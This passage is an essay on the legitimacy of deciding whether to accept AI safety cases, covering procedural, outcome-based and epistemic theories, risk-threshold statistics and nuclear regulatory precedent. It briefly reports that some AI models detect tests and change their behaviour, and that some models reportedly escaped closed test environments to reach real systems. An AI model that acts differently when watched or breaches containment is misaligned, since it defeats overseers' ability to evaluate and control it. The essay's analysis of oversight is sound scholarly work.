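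**Relevant reasons.** The decision must rest on reasons that fair-minded people would agree are relevant. Fair-minded people here are those who want terms they can justify to each other. How often attackers beat the safeguards is clearly relevant, and so is the likely benefit to medicine. A company could not justify its decision to people whose lives are at risk by saying it feared losing customers. The argument that a competitor will release a more dangerous model anyway is harder to judge. Fair-minded people might accept it as relevant if it is true and the company's release would reduce the danger, but they would want evidence.

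Experts working alone may not know which reasons the public would accept. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management* assessed an Ontario effort to manage waiting times for treatment, in which expert panels helped make decisions and the public had no part. The study found that most panels used similar rationales and drew on scientific evidence, but that they only partly met the condition because nobody could know whether the public would have identified or applied the same reasons. A panel of AI specialists would probably also meet it only partly. Adding one member of the public might not be enough. Daniels cites a study of committees on new medical technologies in which the one lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

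The condition rules out bad reasons but doesn't rank good ones, so two deciders could agree on every relevant reason and still disagree about whether to release the model. Daniels expects people to develop shared reasons as they work through real cases. Published decisions on safety cases could serve as precedents in this way, so that a decider who accepted a greater risk than before would have to explain why.

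**Appeal and revision.** Decision-makers have to reconsider when someone brings a good argument or new evidence. An outside researcher who found a way past a model's safeguards could demand a new review, and the reviewer would need the power to suspend access to the model. Abiri proposes published deadlines for these reviews and would have them correct faulty rules as well as individual decisions. But revision is little use after an irreversible step. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy, so appeals against publication have to be heard beforehand.

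**Enforcement.** Someone has to make sure the decider meets the other conditions. This can happen through voluntary or public regulation, according to *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applied the framework to a Ugandan hospital. For an AI company, voluntary regulation is weaker because the company could promise to hear appeals and then break that promise when an appeal threatened an important launch. A regulator or court could hold the company to its promise.

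A company that met all four conditions would have answered much of Lazar's question about how it uses its power, but it would still need to explain who gave it that power. Daniels himself says that the legitimacy of limits depends on who has the moral authority to set them as well as on how they are set.

### When the evidence is dangerous or secret

Some evidence in a safety case could help an attacker, and some contains trade secrets, yet Daniels writes that there must be no secrets where justice is involved. If testers persuaded a model to explain how to make a virus, for example, nobody should publish the instructions, or probably even the prompts that produced them.

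Lazar accepts that other considerations can sometimes outweigh publicity. But he argues that the duty to explain is owed to the political community as a whole, and that deciders can meet it by explaining themselves to the community's representatives in a secure setting. His example is a military that uses AI against an enemy. It should not explain its methods to the enemy, but it should explain them to the elected representatives of the people it defends. A safety case could follow the same pattern:

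| Part of the case | What anyone could read | What only cleared reviewers and representatives could read |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The full risk threshold and the reasons for it | Nothing more |
| Tests | What the testers tried, for how long, and how often they succeeded | The successful prompts and the model's dangerous answers |
| Safeguards | What they should prevent and their known weaknesses in general terms | Details that would help someone defeat them |
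| Review | The reviewers' names, ties to the developer, verdict and disagreements | Their comments on hazardous or commercially secret evidence |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the case, by what right and for what reasons | Any hazardous details behind those reasons |

The objective contains no dangerous information, so a company has no safety reason to hide how much risk it is willing to impose. Test results are riskier to publish, because attackers could use a high failure rate to choose which model to target. The decider could delay publishing that rate until the developer had fixed the weakness, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

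This arrangement has two weaknesses. Few elected representatives can judge a technical annex on virology, so they have to rely on advisers and again face the problem of recognising the right expert. The evidence may also mislead everyone who reads it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares a secret algorithm used in criminal sentencing with recent AI models that can detect a test and change their behaviour. Disclosure would largely solve the problem with the algorithm, because its methods are simple enough for an outsider to check, but a complete record of an AI model's tests could still give a false picture of how it behaves elsewhere. Rost offers the comparison as a hypothesis and made all the assessments himself. If he is right, publicity can show people that the decision-maker followed a fair process, but not that the evidence was sound.

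### Coin tosses, fatal votes and staged hearings

If fairness were all that made a decision legitimate, a coin toss would be enough, because it treats the sick child's parent and the worried neighbour alike and nobody can lobby it. Estlund, who also argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority, raises this objection to justifying democracy by fairness alone.

Christiano's account suggests a reply. A coin gives everyone equal influence only by giving them none, so it does nothing to respect their judgments. But a better lottery avoids this reply. Suppose that everyone casts a ballot, and an official draws one at random and follows it. Each person's judgment now has an equal chance of settling the matter. If 30% of people favour release, the model has a 30% chance of acceptance. If opinion stays the same over ten models, the chance that the lottery accepts at least one is

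$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

A majority vote would reject all ten. The lottery seems a terrible way to decide on a catastrophic risk, even though everyone has the same chance of deciding, partly because one person's ballot overrides everyone else's. The losing side also gets no reasons it could examine or challenge, and Daniels and Sabin's conditions would require such reasons. But once defenders of the procedural view insist on reasons and evidence, they are no longer relying on fairness alone. They can say that people are owed reasons out of respect, whether or not this improves decisions. That is plausible for choosing a risk threshold, but much less plausible for judging whether a filter works, where the main purpose of examining the evidence is to get the answer right.

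A fair vote can also accept a safety case that contains a lethal error, as in the hypothetical mistaken vote. Defenders usually answer that a decision can be legitimate without being correct. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of an acquittal after a fair trial, which people can accept as legitimate even if they disagree with it. Lazar adds that people who authorise someone to govern them partly indemnify her against honest mistakes, provided she follows the proper procedures. The bereaved would then have a weaker complaint against a decision-maker they had authorised than against a chief executive who took the same gamble on her own.

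The acquittal example makes this seem easier than it is, because a mistaken acquittal sets someone free, while releasing a model that kills people is more like convicting an innocent person. Courts require a high standard of proof to prevent wrongful convictions. A fair procedure for safety cases could set a similarly high bar, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority for release.

Christiano doesn't think that fair votes always have authority either. In his view, a democratic decision loses all authority if it clearly violates the core of people's democratic or liberal rights, even if it only bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. He also argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that democratic authority weakens when the same minority persistently loses. But the voters in the example violated nobody's right to vote. They made an honest mistake about the evidence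 and exposed themselves to the same danger as everyone else, so these limits give no reason to call their decision illegitimate.

People who cannot check whether a decision was correct have more reason to check how someone reached it. Critics may reply that accuracy matters more than procedure when lives are at stake. Lazar considers a patient who prefers a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. He answers that clinical trials can show that the treatment works, and that a good doctor wants what is best for the patient. Neither reassurance is available for a catastrophic AI risk, because nobody can run a trial to confirm a probability of one in ten million a year, and the developer profits from the release. This is a good argument for fair procedure, although it values procedure partly as a guard against error.

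The remaining objection is that a company can stage participation after making its decision. It could fix a launch date, then hold public hearings and publish a summary of what people said. On the procedural view, this decision is illegitimate because nobody at the hearings had a say, but outsiders may struggle to tell a staged hearing from a real one. They can check whether the hearing came before the decision, whether rejection was still possible, and whether the decider answered the main objections in writing. But a decider who was never open to persuasion could pass all these tests, so a right of appeal to someone else is better protection than evidence of the decider's sincerity.

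Participation can also be genuine but too narrow. A citizens' panel might have real power to choose a model's safeguards, even though nobody asked the public whether to build the model before the company spent billions of dollars training it. Lazar thinks democracies should ask whether they want such systems at all. Asking early keeps more options open, but people then have to decide before anyone can test the finished model. A safety case for the training run would give them something to examine, though it would have to rely on predictions of the model's capabilities.

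## The view that legitimacy comes from good outcomes

Christiano and Lazar would give people a say over the risks they face even if it didn't improve the decisions. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, denies that anyone has a right to a say on those terms. He calls any political regime "a tool", which people should judge only by comparing its consequences with those of the available alternatives.

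Arneson imagines five strangers stranded on a mountain so steep that they have to rope themselves together. Three are experienced climbers who have guided people to safety before, and two have never climbed. The two ask for an equal vote, because every decision affects all five. Arneson sides with the three, even if they impose their decisions by force. He thinks nobody can insist on taking part in a decision if their involvement makes it worse and other people suffer from the mistakes. To test whether the two have a weak right to vote that the danger outweighs, he lowers the stakes to broken bones or a freezing night outdoors, and he still finds no such right.

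Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, holds that people have a right to political power only to the extent that granting it produces the best consequences overall. This doesn't automatically give experts a right to rule, because he thinks they might make better laws and still leave people worse off, for instance if people lost the public spirit and cooperation that voting encourages. He supports democracy because he expects it to work best in most modern conditions. Applied to safety cases, his view gives the chief executive, the specialists and the public no special claim to decide. A panel that judged every safety case correctly could still be the wrong decider if, say, its secrecy made people refuse the medicines that the models helped to discover.

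Arneson leaves open what counts as a good result. It could be total well-being, a fair distribution of resources, or a society in which people relate to one another as equals. By the last standard, letting a few executives decide how much danger everyone else must live with is itself a bad result, so the outcome view can include much of the procedural view. But Arneson points out that voting can produce inequality too. He describes a Northern Ireland in which every Catholic can vote and speak freely, while a permanent Protestant majority passes laws that keep Catholics subordinate.

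### Output legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf gives results a more limited role in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998). He borrows Abraham Lincoln's phrases to distinguish government "by the people", which has input legitimacy because its decisions express what people want, from government "for the people", which has output legitimacy because its decisions serve their common interest. Governments serve that interest especially by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Individuals cannot protect themselves against an engineered virus, so a regulator that kept dangerous models off the market could claim output legitimacy.

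A company that accepts its own safety case would find it harder to meet Scharpf's output standard, even if its products did a lot of good. The standard also requires protection against people who use power to harm minorities or enrich themselves, and the protections Scharpf has in mind are individual rights, independent courts and elections. A company's senior managers are not elected, and they gain from releasing the model.

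Scharpf also warns that when governments rely on results alone, their arguments become paternalistic. Officials insist that they are doing their best in a dangerous world and that public participation would only make a difficult job harder. Voters then reward or punish the government for unemployment, share prices and even earthquakes, whether or not it had any influence over them.

### "Some bad things"

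In an interview published by Politico on 4 October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained how his company differs from stricter advocates of AI safety. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", as Common Dreams reported in *'Freaking Insane'* (2026). The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he would not give up AI's benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or other misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good with it than bad. But he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. According to *סם אלטמן* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, he also warned that strict limits could leave the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies and people.

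Altman was defending light regulation, not a particular safety case, but accepting a safety case because the benefits outweigh the remaining risk relies on the same reasoning. Illinois governor J. B. Pritzker objected that Altman should not be deciding which bad things humanity has to accept, according to Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*. Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things Altman meant, and suggested the loss of tens of millions of jobs, mass surveillance and mass extinction, among others. He called for a pause on advanced AI instead of waiting to find out which bad things happen, according to The News' *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark*.

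Pritzker's objection would still apply if Altman were right about the benefits. Arneson would not accept the objection in that form, but he would ask whether the world does better when the heads of AI companies make these decisions or when someone else does. We can't tell from Altman's forecast, because a regulator might allow nearly all the same benefits with fewer of the harms.

Sanders's question is partly unfair, because Altman had said he would not accept a catastrophe. But a developer cannot reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero, so refusing catastrophic risk can only mean keeping that probability below some limit. Altman's critics could reasonably ask what his limit is and how he would know a model meets it.

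### Results, forecasts and records

The outcome view has at least three versions, in which a decision's legitimacy depends on what happened, on what the evidence supported at the time, or on the long-run record of the institution that made it.

Judging a decision by its outcome rewards luck, as in the hypothetical reckless release. Suppose that many chief executives act the same way, and that each model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. After ten years, about 90% of the models ($0.99^{10}$) would have caused no disaster, so their releases would count as legitimate. Some of those releases would stop being legitimate the following year, when their models caused a disaster.

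Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases in which praise or blame seems to depend on something outside a person's control. A drunk driver who kills a child usually gets more blame, and a longer sentence, than one who gets home without hitting anyone. There may be good reasons for this, because only the first driver owes something to a child's parents, but neither was entitled to drive drunk. Similarly, a disaster can change what a company owes the victims without changing whether it had the right to take the risk.

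Judging by expected results removes the luck, since both drivers took the same gamble. The expectation can't simply be the decider's own, or a chief executive could make a release legitimate by being optimistic. It has to be the forecast that the evidence supports, and people disagree about that. Suppose that a model would save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and that the only danger is an event that would kill 100 million people. If lives saved and lost are all that matter, the two sides balance when the yearly probability of the event is

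$$\frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

One reviewer puts the probability at one in a million, expects 100 deaths a year and recommends release. Another puts it at one in ten thousand, expects 10,000 deaths a year and recommends rejection. They agree about which results are good, so the decision depends on which of them has read the evidence better. This version of the outcome view therefore relies on the same expert judgment as the epistemic view and has the same problem of recognising the right expert. Altman's comparison of good and bad uses has the same difficulty. Scams are common enough to count, but nobody has a count of rare disasters, and one of those could outweigh all the scams.

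Judging an institution by its record seems to avoid both problems, because luck tends to even out over many decisions and outsiders can check results without following the reasoning. It is also closest to Arneson's view of governments in *Debate*, where he argues that when democracy is legitimate, it is because over time it has better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. The climbers on the mountain have such a record, since each descent soon shows whether their judgment was good, but a body that accepts safety cases would have to wait much longer to find out.

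### What a clean record shows

The earlier calculation for a limit of one in ten million used $(1-p)^n$, the chance of $n$ clean years when each carries the same independent probability $p$ of disaster. After a clean record of any length, the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%, so

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

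The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly probability not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30 million | one in ten million |

Ten years without a disaster rule out only annual probabilities of disaster above about 26%. A system with a 20% chance of disaster each year would still have an 11% chance of going ten years without one. Running many systems at once shortens the time needed, but a hundred systems would still have to run for 300,000 years without a disaster to support an annual limit of one in ten million per system.

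Adding together the records of different AI systems also assumes that the systems fail independently. Models built with similar methods may share a weakness, in which case a hundred system-years without a failure may be little better evidence of safety than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem in software testing, where one test result may make another more likely. It also stresses that tests must include each kind of input as often as it occurs in real use. This is hard to do for an AI system under attack, because attackers look for inputs that testers missed.

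Testers can run thousands of trials without waiting years, but the same arithmetic limits what they can learn. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. The largest of the eight test suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful output, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 701. At that rate, a million similar prompts a year would produce about 1,400 harmful outputs. A model that produces one harmful output per thousand prompts has a 59% chance of producing none in a suite of 520.

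### Evidence before a disaster

Defenders of the outcome view can reply that nobody has to wait for a disaster to learn from outcomes. Aviation investigators learn from planes that nearly collided, and AI reviewers could learn from near misses, small incidents and predictions they can soon check. *Safe AI* (2022) makes the related point that looking at failures alone cannot provide enough confidence that they are rare. Engineers also break a safety target for the whole system into requirements for its parts, and they can test the parts much faster.

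A simple example shows how much this could help. Suppose that a model faces one serious attack a year, which succeeds only if it gets past three safeguards. If each safeguard lets through one attack in 215, and they fail independently, the yearly probability of success is

$$\left(\frac{1}{215}\right)^3 \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

Supporting the figure of one in 215 takes about 645 trials of each safeguard without a failure. Fewer than 2,000 trials in total would then replace the thirty million years, although the confidence that all three limits hold would be about 86% instead of 95%.

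Almost all of that gain comes from assuming that the safeguards fail independently. If one attacker in a thousand has a trick that defeats all three safeguards at once, the yearly probability is at least one in a thousand, which is ten thousand times the limit. Testing each safeguard separately might never reveal the trick.

A near miss could reveal such a problem. If the safeguards were independent, an attack would get past exactly two of them only about once in 15,000 attempts. If that happened among the first few hundred, reviewers would have strong evidence that the safeguards tend to fail together. A few hundred attempts without a near miss would be much weaker evidence that they are independent, so tracking near misses is better for exposing a bad safety case than for confirming a good one. Globes also mentions recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models left closed test environments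 and reached real systems. These incidents count against any safety case that relied on similar containment.

Reviewers can also learn from how often testing turns up something new. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to calculate an upper limit on the probability of encountering a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. Testing continues until the limit falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method assumes that testers draw inputs independently from a single distribution, but an inventive attacker wouldn't choose inputs this way. A low probability of such a failure also doesn't show how much harm it would cause.

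All of this evidence loses value when the system changes. A company that replaces its model every four months collects only a third of a system-year from each, and four months without an incident rules out only yearly probabilities above 99.99%. The company could combine the records of successive models, but that assumes each is no more dangerous than the last. Companies usually replace a model because the new one can do more, and the extra ability may make a safeguard fail. Testers could repeat the 2,000 trials for every version, though they might have only weeks to do it.

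The reviewers' own record remains more useful after these changes, because the same people can keep making and checking predictions. If their predictions about the filters on five successive models were correct, that is a reason to trust their prediction for the sixth, though a weaker one if the sixth model can recognise when it is being tested.

An institution whose authority depends on its record has a motive to avoid looking for near misses or to classify them as routine faults. Someone outside the institution should therefore keep the record, with access to the test logs and the power to publish them. Arneson could support this rule if he expected it to lead to better results, without accepting that the public has any right to the information.

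## Views that combine expert judgment with public decision

Estlund denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule, but he doesn't think fairness is enough either, since a coin toss is perfectly fair. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he suggests that people vote instead of tossing coins because they expect one another's opinions to be at least somewhat intelligent. A theory of legitimacy therefore has to take into account whether a procedure tends to get things right, without giving power to whoever is right most often.

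### Better than a coin toss

Estlund's model is the criminal jury. If a jury acquits someone, others have a duty not to punish him privately, and if it convicts him, the jailer has a duty not to let him go. Within limits, these duties hold even when the jury is wrong. But it is hard to see why anyone should respect verdicts picked at random. A jury's verdict has moral force partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion help jurors tell the guilty from the innocent.

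Estlund thinks democratic decisions have authority for the same kind of reason. Under his view, called epistemic proceduralism, a decision is legitimate if it comes from a procedure that can be shown, in terms every qualified point of view can accept, to do better than chance. If several procedures pass this test, society should use the most accurate one, or something close to it.

A point of view can be qualified without being true. Estlund disqualifies only views like those of crazy or vicious people, so someone who thinks his own race should rule the others has no veto. But a reasonable person who wrongly doubts that AI safety researchers know best still has a veto, so the test rules out government by a named class of experts. Estlund would prefer a less accurate procedure that this person has no good ground to reject.

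Estlund asks for much less accuracy than those defenders of democracy who rely on Condorcet's 1785 theorem. Condorcet proved that if each voter is slightly more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and voters err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Estlund illustrates this with 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. Their majority would actually be right only about 73% of the time, rising to about 98% with 10,000 voters. He doubts that the theorem applies to politics, which often involves more than two options and where people who share a prejudice can do worse than a coin toss. Cerovac (2021), in *Re-Reading Estlund*, repeats his example of Nazi Germany, where a coin toss would probably have produced better laws on race than a vote. If most voters misunderstood an AI system in the same way, adding more voters would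 make the wrong decision more likely.

Estlund relies on discussion to make democracy moderately accurate, but he doesn't expect that discussion to resemble a college seminar. When one side distorts a debate with money or threats, pressure from the other side may bring the result closer to what an honest debate would have produced. For example, if an AI company filled a consultation with experts it had paid, public funding for its critics might improve the result.

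Beating chance is a very low standard for safety cases. A panel that stopped 60% of dangerous systems and passed 60% of safe ones would beat chance, but it would still let through four in ten dangerous systems. The requirement to use the best acceptable procedure matters more. A government that chose this panel would fail Estlund's test if another panel was just as acceptable and would stop 95% of dangerous systems without blocking more safe ones.

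Most people have never consented to their government's authority, so Estlund also has to explain why its decisions bind them. He argues that if it would be wrong for a person to refuse consent to an authority, it binds her as if she had consented. He calls this "normative consent". Cerovac gives the example of a passerby with a duty to help an injured man in the street. If following a doctor's instructions is the best way to help, the passerby has a strong moral reason to accept the doctor's authority. Similarly, a chief executive has a duty not to endanger the public, and she would be wrong to reject the authority of a competent, fairly appointed review panel.

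But Estlund makes this argument only for authority, not for coercion or other invasive acts. A person who wrongly refuses to give blood has still not allowed anyone to take it. Exposing someone to a risk of death seems more like taking her blood than giving her an instruction. Normative consent is therefore a much better explanation of why a company must obey a panel that rejects its safety case than of why the public must bear the remaining risk when the panel accepts one.

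### Whether a review panel could pass

Viehoff allows for appointing experts to offices whose authority rests on something other than expertise, and Estlund's theory is compatible with this too. Cerovac distinguishes making decisions from authorising people to make them. Members of parliament have far more influence over the law than other citizens, but everyone has an equal vote in choosing them. Cerovac argues that experts can likewise have special power if citizens or their representatives grant it through a process in which everyone counts equally.

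A panel could pass Estlund's test if an elected legislature created it, defined its task and could replace its members, and if people with qualified views could also accept that the arrangement tends to reach correct decisions. They could judge this partly from the panel's independence. Cerovac gives the example of a jury, which is not fair if it consists of the defendant's friends or enemies. As further evidence, the government could mix invented safety cases containing deliberate flaws with the real ones, and publish how many of those flaws the panel found.

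On this kind of view, a company's own safety team could not legitimately decide to accept a safety case, even if it were more accurate than any public panel. Nobody outside the company authorised it, and a reasonable outsider can doubt that employees will be impartial about a release that could make their employer billions of dollars.

The panel's voting rule matters too. Estlund discusses a committee that may give tenure only to candidates who are excellent at both teaching and research. The same puzzle arises if a safety case depends on two claims, that a filter blocks dangerous requests and that nobody can steal the model:

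| | The filter works | The model is secure | The safety case succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Second reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Third reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel accepts the case if it votes on each claim, and rejects it if it votes on the conclusion. This doesn't trouble Estlund, who wants good decisions and doesn't need a group's votes to form a consistent set of beliefs. He would use whichever method was more accurate. When a case needs every claim to be true, voting on the conclusion is more cautious, because a majority that accepts the conclusion must also accept each claim. A legislature that fears a wrong acceptance more than a wrong rejection has a reason to require a vote on the conclusion.

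### Peter and the town engineer

The philosopher Fabienne Peter objects to the standard of correctness in Estlund's theory. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008), she argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that is politically and epistemically fair, and that no standard outside the process determines its legitimacy. Political fairness requires equality between the participants. Epistemic fairness concerns how they exchange knowledge, for instance whether people get a hearing for what they know.

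One of her reasons is that people have good grounds for ranking outcomes differently, so nobody can identify the ideal outcome without involving them. She also thinks a standard of correctness makes lasting disagreement look like somebody's mistake, when it may mean that nobody has understood the problem properly.

Like Christiano's case for an equal say, these reasons apply better to setting the risk threshold than to judging whether a filter works. If a fair discussion wrongly concluded that the filter worked, Peter could call the decision to rely on it mistaken but still legitimate. She would then have to call a decision legitimate even if the fair process behind it was hopeless at finding faults. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* argues more broadly that her view cannot answer the standard objections to purely procedural theories.

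Peter's later work gives accuracy a larger role. In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, Peter (2016) imagines a town considering a new bridge, where the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable. If the town engineer can tell, a vote would be redundant, or even crazy. She contrasts this with a minimum wage law. Economists, politicians and voters disagree about whether the law would raise unemployment, and after comparing evidence, neither side can show that the other has made a mistake. Each side should then become less confident. No expert has the authority to settle the question, so a democratic decision is appropriate.

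Peter also uses the bridge example to argue against Estlund, whose view requires someone to judge that democratic procedures tend to reach correct decisions. If some people know enough about the correct decisions to judge this, she argues, the town could let them decide, and any remaining case for democracy would not depend on accuracy. This doesn't seem to follow, because people can see that cross-examination exposes liars without knowing who committed every burglary. Similarly, the invented safety cases would show how good a panel is at finding flaws without showing whether a real system is safe.

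Decisions about AI safety resemble both of Peter's examples. Testers can often settle whether a particular attack gets past a filter, much as the engineer can inspect the bridge. But Ziosi and colleagues report that rapid technological change has left frontier AI risk management without a stable scientific consensus, so on some questions there may be no equivalent of the town engineer. Even with a bridge, the engineer can estimate how often bridges of this design collapse, but the town has to decide how rare collapse must be for a bridge to count as stable.

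### Letting the public set the limit

A common practical proposal is for the public, or a regulator acting for it, to set the tolerable risk and for experts to judge whether a safety case meets it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds and want wider discussion of how much risk society will accept. Developers would then estimate the risk from their systems and explain their reasoning, for example in a safety case. The regulator would check the estimates and might have to make its own. Because these estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, not yet as strict rules.

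Koessler and colleagues give practical reasons for setting a limit in advance. Doing so makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable, and can bring business conduct closer to what society cares about. They say less about why regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the limit. Estlund and Cerovac suggest an answer: a regulator's power can come from a legislature that citizens elect on equal terms. The regulator's claim would be weaker if it took its limit from the companies it regulates.

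Whoever sets the limit has to make several choices that testing cannot settle. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Another choice is what the limit should cover.

- **Kinds of risk.** American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. If a regulator divided AI risk into ten categories and gave each one the limit it had meant for the whole, it would allow ten times as much risk.
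- **Time.** A limit on harm within twelve months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.
- **Comparison.** A regulator could count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. But if existing risk includes competitors' models, each company could point to the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on country and industry. They also find that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, so even a familiar limit may never have had much public discussion.

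Shipping regulators made a more systematic attempt. They used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances.

### Sizewell B and the limits of tolerable risk

British nuclear regulation shows how a government might discuss such a limit in public. The Central Electricity Generating Board, then the state electricity company for England and Wales, wanted to build a reactor called Sizewell B. The public inquiry into the plan lasted from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, noted that the company's safety criteria differed from the principles government inspectors used to judge safety cases. ONR, Britain's present nuclear regulator,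 records that he asked for a review to remove avoidable inconsistencies.

Layfield also thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation. In his 1986 report, he recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. As a result, the Health and Safety Executive published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

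The Executive wrote that final judgments about tolerable risk are "not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who bear the risk, who are entitled to the best technical advice. It acknowledged that people had tended to leave such questions to experts. It disagreed with some experts who thought that the figures were too difficult for the public, or that discussing them would provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

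It also distinguished tolerable risk from acceptable risk. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it more or less as it is. Koessler and colleagues report the figures that ONR was using in 2020, which fit into the Executive's framework as follows:

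| Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | The operator may not run the plant in any ordinary circumstances |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | The operator need not reduce the risk further, but must show that it will stay this low |

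The Executive compared levels of risk with everyday dangers. Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carried a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, a gas fire or explosion at home about 1 in a million, and lightning about 1 in 10 million. The upper limit of 1 in 10,000 was close to the average risk of dying on British roads at the time, when traffic killed over 5,000 people a year.

In the British system, when a risk falls between the two limits, an operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Inspectors judge what is grossly disproportionate. Because the higher limit is a hundred times the lower one, in practice they make many value judgments as well as factual ones.

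The division of labour is clearer between the Executive and the commission above it, the Health and Safety Commission. Its members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public. The commission could set general policy, but the law barred it from telling the Executive how to decide a particular licence. A similar arrangement for AI could let a representative body choose the risk threshold while keeping it out of individual reviews.

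The public had less influence over the limits themselves. Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, shows that ministers had already approved Sizewell B when the Executive published its document on 4 February 1988. Officials and outside advisers had written it, including a psychologist, a specialist in software reliability and the chairman of an industrial gas company. Hansard (1989) records that the comments came from "a number of individuals and organisations", and people who choose to comment on such a document may not be typical of the public.

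Public scrutiny did have some effect. An inquiry into another proposed reactor, at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely, and the Executive says this led to a benchmark for new plants well below the level it regards as intolerable. Other regulators later adopted the general approach, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its safety goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It held workshops, published a draft for comment in 1982, began a trial of the goals in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986. For people living near a plant, the goals limit the risk of a quick death in a reactor accident to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and they set the same percentage for deaths from cancer. Koessler and colleagues cite the 1983 version as an example of public consultation, and note that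 the commission had compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. The commissioners made the decision after the public had a chance to comment on the draft.

The 1983 version measured individual risk within one mile of a plant and the risk to society within 50 miles. An AI system that could contribute to harm anywhere has no comparable area in which to measure risk. If each of the world's eight billion people faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, about 800,000 would be expected to die each year. Even a risk of 1 in a million would mean about 8,000 deaths a year. A regulator could follow the British practice of publishing limits and inviting comment, but using the same numerical limits for AI would permit a catastrophe.

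### When reviewers report only probabilities

The division of labour assumes that reviewers can judge the evidence without deciding how bad it would be to be wrong. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug was free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. On this argument, a reviewer who declares that a model's safeguards work has already judged how much danger a mistaken acceptance could create.

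Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. If a vaccine might be given to either children or animals, for instance, a probability that it is safe is more useful than a single verdict that it is safe enough, because people can apply a different limit for each use. If Jeffrey is right, reviewers of safety cases can report the probability of disaster and let the public choose the limit.

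A simple example shows how much would remain for the public to decide. Suppose that going ahead with a release brings someone a benefit $B$ if there is no disaster and a loss $L$ if there is one, and that refusing brings neither. If $p$ is the probability of disaster, someone who cares only about the expected result accepts when

$$(1-p)B - pL > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

The developer and an outsider agree that $p$ is 1%, but they have different amounts at stake:

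| | Benefit $B$ | Loss $L$ | Highest acceptable $p$ | Expected result when $p$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | +8.9 |
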